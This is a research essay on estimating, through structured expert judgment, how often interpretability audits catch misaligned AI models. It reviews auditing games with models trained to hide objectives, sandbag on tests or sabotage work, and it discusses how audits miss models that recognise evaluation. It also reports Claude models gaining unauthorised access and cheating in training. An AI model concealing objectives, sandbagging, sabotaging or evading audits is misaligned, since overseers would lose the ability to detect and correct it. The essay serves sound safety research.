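# Using structured expert judgment to estimate how well interpretability audits detect misaligned AI

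## The detection probability and why risk models ask experts for it

An alignment audit is a time-limited investigation of whether an AI model has undesired objectives or hidden behaviours. Developers now run such audits on their own models. Anyone estimating the risk from a misaligned model, meaning one with objectives or dispositions its developers did not want, has to decide how much protection an audit gives. For this they need the detection probability, which is the chance that a specified audit flags a model, given that the model is misaligned in a specified way.

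There is no established value for the detection probability. To measure it directly, researchers would need a supply of advanced models that they knew to be misaligned, and they would have to try the audit on each. The nearest substitute is the auditing game, an experiment in which auditors examine models and the organisers already know whether each one has a hidden behaviour. Too few of these experiments have been run to establish the probability. Other fields, notably nuclear safety, have handled the same difficulty with structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities and combining them. No published study appears to have applied it to the detection probability of an alignment audit.

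### Audits, access and two kinds of error

What auditors can find depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. Interpretability is the family of methods that read these internal computations, so it requires white-box access. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as inferring how models function by observing their output, which would also include black-box work. The narrower sense is more useful here because the case for an interpretability audit is that a model may behave well under examination and still carry internal traces of a hidden objective.

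Some current audits look only at what the model writes and does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes loss-of-control tests in which a frontier model plays the auditor. Each scenario gives the model under test a task and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself that the task never requires it to touch. A grader scores the result from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more means that the model attempted or carried out a clear violation. The tests measure propensity, the rate at which the model takes such opportunities in constructed scenarios, rather than detection probability. A safe model would have a rate of zero, but so would a misaligned model if the scenarios failed to provoke it. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often this kind of audit catches a misaligned model.

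An audit can also flag a model that has nothing wrong with it, and the chance of this is the false-alarm rate. A detection probability means little without that rate, since an audit that flags every model has a detection probability of 1 and is useless. Modellers often leave it out. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) multiplies a catch rate, a reporting probability and a factor for evidence to get the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault, but it covers only missed faults, not false alarms. It does usefully distinguish catching a fault from reporting it, since an auditor may catch a fault and not report it. Its reporting probability runs from 0.6 to 1.0 across three grades of audit (a fourth, in which the reviewer and the reviewed are the same, gets 0). The paper stipulates all of these figures rather than measuring them.

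### Where the number sits in a risk calculation

Suppose that a model is misaligned with probability 0.10 and that an audit has a detection probability of 0.8. The chance that the model is misaligned and the audit misses it is 0.10 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02. With a detection probability of 0.4 the chance is 0.10 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. Halving the detection probability has tripled the risk that remains, because that risk depends on the share of misaligned models that slip through, not on the share that the auditors catch. (The sum assumes that the developer repairs or withholds every model that the audit flags.)

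A decision-maker who has just seen a model pass will usually want a different figure, the chance that this model is misaligned given that it passed. Calculating it also requires the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 0.1, the probability that a model is sound and passes is 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of misalignment after a pass is then the probability that a model is misaligned and passes, divided by the total probability of passing. The table illustrates both figures for four detection probabilities.

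| Detection probability | Misaligned and missed | Misaligned, given a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The remaining risk is ten times higher at a detection probability of 0.9 than at 0.99, so an expert's estimate of "somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99" is less precise than it may seem. At a detection probability of 0.8, more than half of the flagged models would be sound (0.09 sound against 0.08 misaligned), which matters to whoever has to act on the flag.

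The detection probability is a kind of parameter familiar to risk analysts in older industries. They describe a risk scenario as a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, with barriers along the way that hold or fail, and they assign a probability to each. Touzet and colleagues list interpretability tools among the barriers that might prevent humans from losing control of a powerful AI agent. The detection probability is the chance that such a barrier holds at one point in the chain.

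*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how alignment might change as models grow, describes the same dependence more formally. If auditors know their detection probability p, they can estimate how many failures exist by dividing the number they found by p. If they do not know p, an audit that only adds newly found failures to the known ones gives only an upper bound on how well aligned the system is. The paper also considers the case where audits get worse as models get larger, in which audited alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

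### EleutherAI's observability parameter

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a quantitative model of AI governability in 2026 that needed a number of roughly this kind. The model tracks the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI systems and divides it into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Uncooperative work, roughly, makes future systems harder to oversee or correct and tends to pass the same tendency on to them. Developers and cooperative AI systems build up a stock *m* of ways to catch and fix uncooperative behaviour. A second stock, *e*, consists of openings for failure, and it grows because automation keeps producing new kinds of failure and because uncooperative systems work on evasion. Observability is O = m / (m + e), the share of current uncooperative behaviour that the ways to catch and fix it cover.

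The authors set current observability at 0.5, with a range of 0.3 to 0.9. They say they have no direct estimate, so they drew on two proxies. In experimental testbeds, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of agents that were hiding a side task, depending on what the monitor could see. In cybersecurity, the share of intrusions that organisations detect themselves has stayed near 43% for a decade. Neither proxy is very close to the quantity in the model. The authors list current observability among several important parameters that rest on "weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments", which better evidence could readily overturn.

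The choice of detection probability changes the estimated true rate of misbehaviour. The authors take the observed rate to be 2.5% and divide it by a detection probability of 0.5 to get a true rate of 5%. A detection probability of 0.3 would have given 8.3%, and 0.9 would have given 2.8%. They then use the true rate to estimate how much uncooperative work cooperative labour produces by accident. In the central run, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% of AI labour, above their 10% threshold for a high-risk trajectory.

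Copying the 0.5 into the previous section's calculation would be a mistake, because EleutherAI's observability is a share of behaviour, counted by task across a whole workforce of AI systems, while the detection probability concerns a verdict on one model. Observability also reflects the combined effect of accumulated monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data, whereas the detection probability covers one investigation with a fixed budget and fixed access. The two can differ greatly. If a model misbehaves ten times while auditors watch, and they catch each instance independently with probability 0.5, they will catch at least one with probability 0.999. But if the model has a single concealed objective and never acts on it during the audit, there is no misbehaviour to catch, and detection depends on whether the auditors can find the objective by other means. Both quantities describe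 only what gets caught. EleutherAI's model omits false alarms entirely, and EleutherAI says this makes it poorly suited to estimating the cost of control efforts.

As an improvement, they also propose keeping old models and the settings in which developers used them, and auditing those models again with newer tools. What the new audit finds and the old one missed gives a delayed estimate of how much the old one caught. Anthropic's published model cards (the documents that accompany a model's release) provide a first hint, since successive versions of an automated audit tend to score the same model as more misaligned. The scores are points on a scale, not rates, and the judge models changed from card to card, so this is some evidence that earlier audits missed things but almost no evidence of how many they missed.

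### What structured elicitation adds to asking

EleutherAI's team arrived at 0.5 in the ordinary way, by weighing the evidence, most of which AI systems had gathered, and settling on a value. Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin (2005), in *Formal Expert Judgement*, a European Commission overview, would class that as informal judgment or something near it. In informal judgment an expert's reasoning stays implicit and largely undocumented, while formal judgment records the assumptions, reasoning and numbers so that others can appraise them. EleutherAI published its reasons, which is more than many analysts do, but one team's reasons don't show how much other competent people would differ.

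An opinion poll shows how widely views vary in a population, but it is a poor way to estimate a quantity because respondents usually answer unprepared and nobody checks whether they are good at this sort of question. An elicitation is meant to produce a defensible statement of uncertainty about a quantity. The organisers define the quantity precisely, choose a panel for its knowledge, and train the panel to express uncertainty as probability. The experts then study the evidence on their own before anybody asks them for a number. An interviewer who knows probability questions each expert about their reasoning and checks that the answers are consistent. The organisers combine the judgments only after these interviews, then test how much the result depends on any one expert and write everything up.

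The procedure draws on two earlier methods. The first is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the early 1950s. A monitoring team sent experts a questionnaire, which they answered independently and anonymously. The team set aside the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, sent the rest back to the experts, and invited revisions. The rounds continued until the group reached some degree of consensus. Later practitioners kept the rounds, the anonymity and the controlled feedback, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. But early Delphi studies asked for a single best guess, which gave no indication of uncertainty. One variant relied on experts who rated their own expertise highly, until it turned out that these ratings did not match objective expertise and that women consistently rated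 themselves lower than men. Simola and colleagues fairly add that many applications of Delphi were poorly conducted, and that this is not a fault in the method itself.

The other source is nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events and assigning a probability to each. Many of those events had little or no operating record, so the analysts relied on expert judgment for much of their input. The Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants, NUREG-1150, used expert judgment far more formally. Its experts discussed their analyses without disclosing any numbers, then gave their estimates in separate interviews. Through the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission jointly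 studied the uncertainty in computer codes that predict the consequences of nuclear accidents. That work led to a manual by Cooke and Goossens (1999), the *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*.

AI risk modellers have begun to use structured expert judgment. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the parameters of a risk model using the IDEA protocol, which is based on the Delphi method. This is the closest precedent for eliciting a detection probability, but not an especially close one, because cybersecurity experts can reason from a record of real attacks.

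### Overconfidence

These procedures are meant mainly to counter overconfidence, which here means only that the true value falls outside experts' ranges more often than the experts said it would. To test for it, an analyst can ask an expert for many ranges that should each contain the true value with 98% probability, then look up the answers. About 2% of the true values should fall outside their ranges. If 30% do, the ranges were far too narrow, however distinguished the expert is.

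*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports a survey in which experts were overconfident. They gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 75% of the time, but on average fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside. Laypeople did worse, so expertise helped. The survey was informal and had only four questions, so it is a poor basis for estimating how overconfident experts generally are, but Simola and colleagues count overconfidence among the most important biases in expert judgment.

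Part of the trouble is that people asked for a probability seldom have one in mind, so they start from whatever value is at hand and adjust it, usually not enough. In a well-known experiment, which Simola and colleagues recount, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 for those who had seen 10 and 45 for those who had seen 65. The same habit leads people to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, which is a particular hazard with audits. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors succeed only if they choose a suitable tool, the tool brings up the relevant internal feature, and they recognise it for what it is. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before, the audit succeeds about half the time (0.51), but an expert who starts from 0.8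 may well adjust only to 0.7.

Formal elicitation procedures are meant to reduce errors in experts' estimates by training the experts, collecting their estimates separately before any discussion, and asking for ranges as well as best guesses. Cooke's classical model also weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers, but none of these methods can give experts knowledge that the field does not have.

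### Elicitation as a substitute for better evaluations

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, attributes risk modellers' heavy reliance on experts to the limits of AI evaluations. Most evaluations are designed to give reproducible results and to compare models under controlled, simplified conditions. Risk models need inputs about the world outside, where adversaries adapt and harm takes many steps, and evaluation results do not translate into such inputs. Modellers therefore ask experts to provide them, so elicitation partly compensates for shortcomings in how people design evaluations. Jackson, Raman and colleagues warn that relying on elicitation too much shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

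The paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse, along with some loss-of-control risks, and does not discuss audits as a parameter, but its diagnosis seems to apply to them too. A behavioural audit of the kind in the *Beam Model Technical Report* yields a propensity score. A risk modeller cannot derive a detection probability from that score, so experts have to estimate how the two are related. Repeated audits of many models with known faults of different kinds, for instance, would leave the experts less to guess.

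Jackson and colleagues point out that expert judgment itself depends on evaluations and real incidents, because experts struggle to give informed answers without prior data to calibrate on. A panel estimating the detection probability of interpretability audits would therefore depend heavily on the few auditing games that researchers have run.

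## What auditing experiments have measured

### Diagnosing a faulty model

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes an auditing game built around a single model. Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, to exploit errors in reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judgment. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. Because it also exploited errors outside those 47, they were confident that it had acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models. They also trained it never to admit this.

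Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. After some open-ended work, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams answered correctly. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. Access was decisive because a small part of the data described the 52 errors, so a team that found it could get the full list. Anthropic warns that real training data may contain no such convenient explanation, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

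On the best-performing team, one researcher found the revealing data in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's activations into features, each ideally matching a recognisable concept. Anthropic then found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's prompt worked just as well. The autoencoder did better on a harder problem. When the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, a search for similar text found only more recipes, but the features active at that moment included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the work did not settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

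The game also differs from the task that a detection probability describes. The teams had to work out what was wrong with the model, which demands more than flagging it, but they already knew that something was wrong. The game included no sound model, so no team could raise a false alarm.

### Telling misaligned models from sound ones

Two later games mixed misaligned models with sound ones, and they had opposite results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether auditors could catch models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their true ability on tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and three were sound. The red team could also give any model harmless but odd habits to confuse the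 auditors.

A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing. In an earlier trial game, the models were simpler and the red team made little effort to disguise them, but one of the two sandbagging models still went undetected.

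The interpretability evidence in the main game was better than one would guess from the verdicts. The blue team used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that score a model's activations for some property, in this case deception. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many of the tests, and Taylor and colleagues judge them significantly more effective than the black-box methods. But the harmless habits also triggered the probes on sound models. The team had trouble interpreting the scores, choosing a threshold, and checking that the probes worked. It relied mostly on transcripts and prompting instead, and these misled it. An expert who knows only that the probes picked out a sandbagger would overestimate the audit's probability of detection, which also depends on whether the auditors believe a correct reading.

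Training the models gave the most useful signal. After training on one correct answer from a test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the method was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Measured detection and false-alarm rates also depend on the credence at which a model is flagged. To win the game outright, the blue team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every sandbagger and no more than 50% for every sound model, with legible evidence for each accusation. A credence of 70% would have been a failure for either kind of model. Under a rule that flagged any model above 60%, that credence would have counted as a detection for a sandbagger and a false alarm for a sound model.

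Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an easier test to a version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They built five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade an audit. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to classify the models.

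The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two sound models. The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were lost when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if the models had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, because the sound variants in the game misbehaved more than that model does.

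The result shows that anyone estimating an audit's detection probability has to specify who reads the output and for how long. It doesn't measure what interpretability contributes, because this was a behavioural audit.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes an audit that missed a model researchers had trained to insert flaws into code only under certain conditions, which the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the behaviour, and the company points out that its staff's current use of its models would not have triggered it. Anthropic's audits had detected misaligned models in every earlier exercise of this kind, but the 2025 game was the only major exercise in which the company had extensively optimised the model to be hard to diagnose.

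The same document reports two exercises with less clear-cut results. In one, an automated audit identified the odd behaviour of 7 out of 10 models instructed to behave oddly. In the other, the audit scored four subtly misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than their baselines, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four variants. The review also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. A reviewer who flagged any model with concerning behaviour would therefore have flagged all the baselines as well as all the misaligned variants.

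### What interpretability tools add

The largest experiment replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so the same audit could be repeated with different tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each. These range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then trained the models not to reveal it, using a milder or a stricter method. The combinations give 56 models.

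The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 tool configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each audit it submitted up to ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration.

The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone in the results announced in March 2026, and 35.5% of the time in the paper. The best tools were black-box tools in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. Sheshadri and colleagues report success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% for three such tools. Simpler versions, in which the agent wrote its own prompts, did no better than chat alone.

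The effect of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained with documents and the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations, the tools made almost no difference. With the stricter concealment training, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. One of the five, honesty steering, adds a vector to the model's activations to make its answers more honest, but it cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steered models often claimed faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

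Some individual cases look much better. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in 8, because the tool showed it features about AI governance, which it then asked about. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, it found the behaviour in 14. But it reached 15 with two of the black-box tools, so reading the model's internals was not necessary here.

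Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that surfaced relevant evidence often failed to improve the agent's conclusions, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Agents neglected some useful tools, and in other cases could not separate relevant output from noise or form the right hypothesis from good evidence. For example, one model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A study that checks only whether a tool's output contains the answer will therefore overstate the detection probability of an audit that uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

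Results like these go out of date quickly. *AuditBench* found that honesty steering hurt auditing performance, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports discovery rates of about 0.83 to 0.91 with a new version of the tool. On the same models, the original tool reached 0.35 to 0.39, and an agent without steering reached 0.42 to 0.44. The new tool's developers ran the test themselves, and only on the models trained with documents, which are the easier half of the benchmark. Even so, a panel that relied on the original result would have badly underestimated how well steering can work on those models.

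Another new method lightly trains the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples to bring out hidden behaviour. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), it works without knowledge of what triggers the behaviour, but it has not yet been compared with other auditing methods.

### How much the counts settle

Three successes in three attempts are evidence of a high detection probability, but they leave a wide range of plausible values. Suppose that before the 2025 game an analyst considered every value of the detection probability p between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of three successes in a row is p³, so the analyst should now weight each value of p in proportion to p³. The probability that the true value lies below x is then x⁴. Setting x⁴ to 0.05 and 0.95 gives a 90% interval of about 0.47 to 0.99.

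This range is very wide for a risk model. In the earlier example of an AI with a 0.10 chance of being misaligned, the remaining risk is 0.053 at the bottom of the interval and 0.0013 at the top, a factor of about forty.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the three teams' results as independent. The teams all audited the same model, with the same revealing documents in its training data, so whatever made the audit easy for one team made it easy for the others. If the three successes count as a single trial, the interval widens to between 0.22 and 0.97. The calculation also leaves out the team without training data. Including it, for three successes in four, gives 0.34 to 0.92, but that figure combines results from two kinds of access, and a real audit would have only one.

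The table applies the same calculation to the games with human auditors, taking every trial as independent.

| Game | Detected | 90% interval for detection | Sound models flagged | 90% interval for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (teams with training data) | 3 of 3 | 0.47 to 0.99 | none in the game | – |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training the models | 1 of 2 | 0.14 to 0.86 | 3 of 3 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
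| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0 of 2 | 0.02 to 0.63 |

Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from their game because they consider ten models (including those in the trial) and one blue team too few.

*AuditBench* reports far more audits, 896 for each tool configuration. The standard error on the 35.5% success rate would be under two percentage points if those audits were independent, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and success varies widely between them. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. If each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success, repeating an audit five times would detect the behaviour at least once 89% of the time. Repetition adds much less if the agent nearly always finds some behaviours and almost never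 finds others.

The *AuditBench* figure is also not strictly a detection probability. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the agent always had to submit guesses, so the benchmark has no false-alarm rate. To succeed, the agent had to name the behaviour, and it had ten chances to do so. An agent that became suspicious for the wrong reason failed, although in a real audit its suspicion might have delayed a release.

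Combining the results of all these experiments would only estimate how often auditors catch the models that researchers have chosen to build, and researchers can raise or lower that rate by building easier or harder ones. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group better resembles future frontier models. Organisers can still use such results to update a prior or to test experts, but the experts have to judge how closely the planted cases resemble the real one.

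### Conditions that no experiment covers

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately implanted the models' faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, which may make their models easier to audit than one whose misalignment emerged more diffusely. This concern is greatest for interpretability, because its tools are used to find such changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, likewise finds it unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours would also help with naturally occurring ones. But implanted faults could also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that underperforms through explicit reasoning might be easier to catch than theirs, because auditors could read the reasoning,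 or harder if it adapts to resist them.

Some evidence comes from misalignment that nobody trained in on purpose. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, and acknowledges that its pre-release auditing did not warn of misalignment this severe. Its testing had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both behaviours, so whether the audits failed depends partly on what they were meant to detect. They succeeded if the target was any reckless behaviour, but not if it was recklessness serious enough to attack real systems. The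 incidents came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often audits detect misalignment.

None of the games tested a model that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised this possibility as its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

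Interpretability can partly check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test and looked for changes in behaviour. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real.

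Auditing experiments have also largely not tested sabotage that looks like ordinary error. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers, but much of the work developers now give AI systems is open-ended. To catch a model that does such work slightly badly on purpose, auditors might have to compare its average performance with what it could have achieved. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. In Anthropic's 7-out-of-10 exercise, one of the three models that the automated audit missed was subtly underperforming on research in a way that auditors could mistake for lack of ability.

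Future systems will also be more capable than any model in these games. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B or Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5, none of which is still at the frontier. Greater capability could help a misaligned model hide its misalignment, but it would also improve the agents that audit it. The experiments provide almost no evidence about which effect is larger, because none varied the capability of both the auditor and the audited model while keeping the hidden behaviour fixed.

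## What experts believe about interpretability, and who should be on the panel

Because experiments have settled so little, an elicited detection probability will depend heavily on who supplies it. Researchers' public disagreements about interpretability are mostly about what it could become and how much effort it deserves, but a detection probability concerns a specified audit at a specified time. Organisers therefore need to work out which disagreements are relevant to that probability before they invite anyone.

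### A dependable test for hidden problems

The best-known optimist is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he hoped for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault in an advanced model, including deception and power-seeking. He thinks behaviour is unreliable evidence about a deceptive model because deceit is what the auditors are looking for. He compares behavioural testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

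He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models. But in 2025 he thought the practice was too undeveloped for governments to require it.

Amodei's later essays ask for other safeguards and more time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described looking inside a model as one of several independent ways to make it safe, and reported that Anthropic had begun using interpretability in its pre-release audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wanted developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought the delay would help interpretability,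 among other work. His request fits a fear he had already expressed in 2025, that AI would advance faster than the tools for examining it, and doesn't withdraw the 2027 goal.

### One safeguard among several

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said he now sees a high chance of a medium benefit, where he used to see a low chance of an enormous one. He thinks that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be incredibly helpful, provided that developers combine it with other safeguards that have different gaps.

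Nanda has loosely described high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, and he doubts that any current approach will meet that standard for systems far more capable than people. An expert could agree with him and still give a present-day audit a detection probability of 0.9, while someone who shared Amodei's hopes for 2035 could give the same audit 0.3. Whether an expert sides with Nanda or Amodei is therefore a poor predictor of the number they would give.

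### Doubts about what it adds

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) is the best-known attack on the field. Segerie argued that other methods could probably do better at almost everything people want to use interpretability for, and that auditing for deception was out of reach. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, the discovery would far more likely have come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability alone. He admitted deliberately erring towards overly strong claims so that readers would dispute them.

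Segerie was later surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, and he now considers "out of reach" a little too strong. But when he reviewed his own post, he still thought that auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability.

One reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, points out that a critique as general as Segerie's must show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. That is hard to show, and a defender can answer the critique by describing plausible futures in which interpretability helps. Neither side needs to estimate how often a particular audit succeeds, so an expert could accept the reply and still think that today's audits usually fail.

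Other parts of the debate have even less to do with the parameter. Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other safety research. Segerie worried in 2023 that it might help developers build more capable systems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, considers the view that gathering evidence messily is more cost-effective for now than looking for deeper theories. These disputes are about where to put money and talent, and an expert could take either side without changing their estimate of what a given audit would catch. An expert's position on four other disputes should affect that estimate.

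### Whether auditors can show that deception is absent

Wiblin asked Nanda whether deception could always be hiding in the part of a model that researchers don't understand, even if they understood 90% of it. They currently understand far less. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean it had found about 3%.

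This rules out any proof that a model is free of deception, but auditors can still have a good chance of catching a deceptive model without one. The 3% is a poor guide to the detection probability because auditors look for features related to deception instead of sampling at random. A hidden objective may also involve many features, and auditors need to recognise only one or two of them.

Wiblin's introduction to the interview is more hopeful. He says interpretability should help to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, though this is an aspiration rather than a measurement. Suppose a tool achieved it, and a model's hidden objective corresponded to a single concept that was no harder to read than any other. If the concept became active once during the audit, the tool would pick it up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it became active many times, the probability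 would approach 0.9 but not exceed it, because there would still be a 10% chance that the tool could not read that concept at all. The probability would be lower if the model had learned to hide its objective. The auditors would also have to recognise what the tool showed them, which the agents in *AuditBench* often failed to do.

A harder problem is that the concept may not become active at all. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception while auditors watch. It may have no plans to seize power because it has never had the opportunity, much as a robot that cleans factories has no plans for the jungle. Amodei thinks interpretability could, in principle, overcome this. Understanding how a model works might allow auditors to deduce what it would do in a situation they can't test.

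The experts have to judge whether a disposition leaves readable traces when the model isn't acting on it. Something in the weights must produce the behaviour when the right conditions arise, but current tools mostly read activations, which depend on what the model is processing. Anthropic failed to catch its own model that carried out sabotage only under certain conditions, but this doesn't show that a good interpretability tool would have caught it.

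### Whether results on deliberately trained models carry over

Amodei was encouraged in 2025 by the success of several teams in Anthropic's auditing game, some of which had used interpretability tools productively. How much this should encourage a panellist depends on how closely the game's planted faults resemble natural ones.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) gives a reason to discount such results heavily. He thinks researchers must resolve fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction before they can have interpretability that "works and generalizes robustly". A panellist who agrees should hardly change their estimate after a success or a failure in an auditing game, since neither would be much evidence about a different kind of model. *AuditBench* supports some of this caution, since the agent's success depended heavily on how researchers had instilled and concealed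 the same behaviours.

Amodei also describes a case that falls between planted and natural faults. Anthropic trained Claude in real production environments where it could cheat, while instructing it not to. Claude cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it must be a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers set up the conditions but did not choose the resulting misalignment or train the model to conceal it. Auditing games with models like this one would be better evidence on transfer than more games with planted faults. Until someone runs them, an expert who is unsure about transfer should give a range that is wide in both directions.

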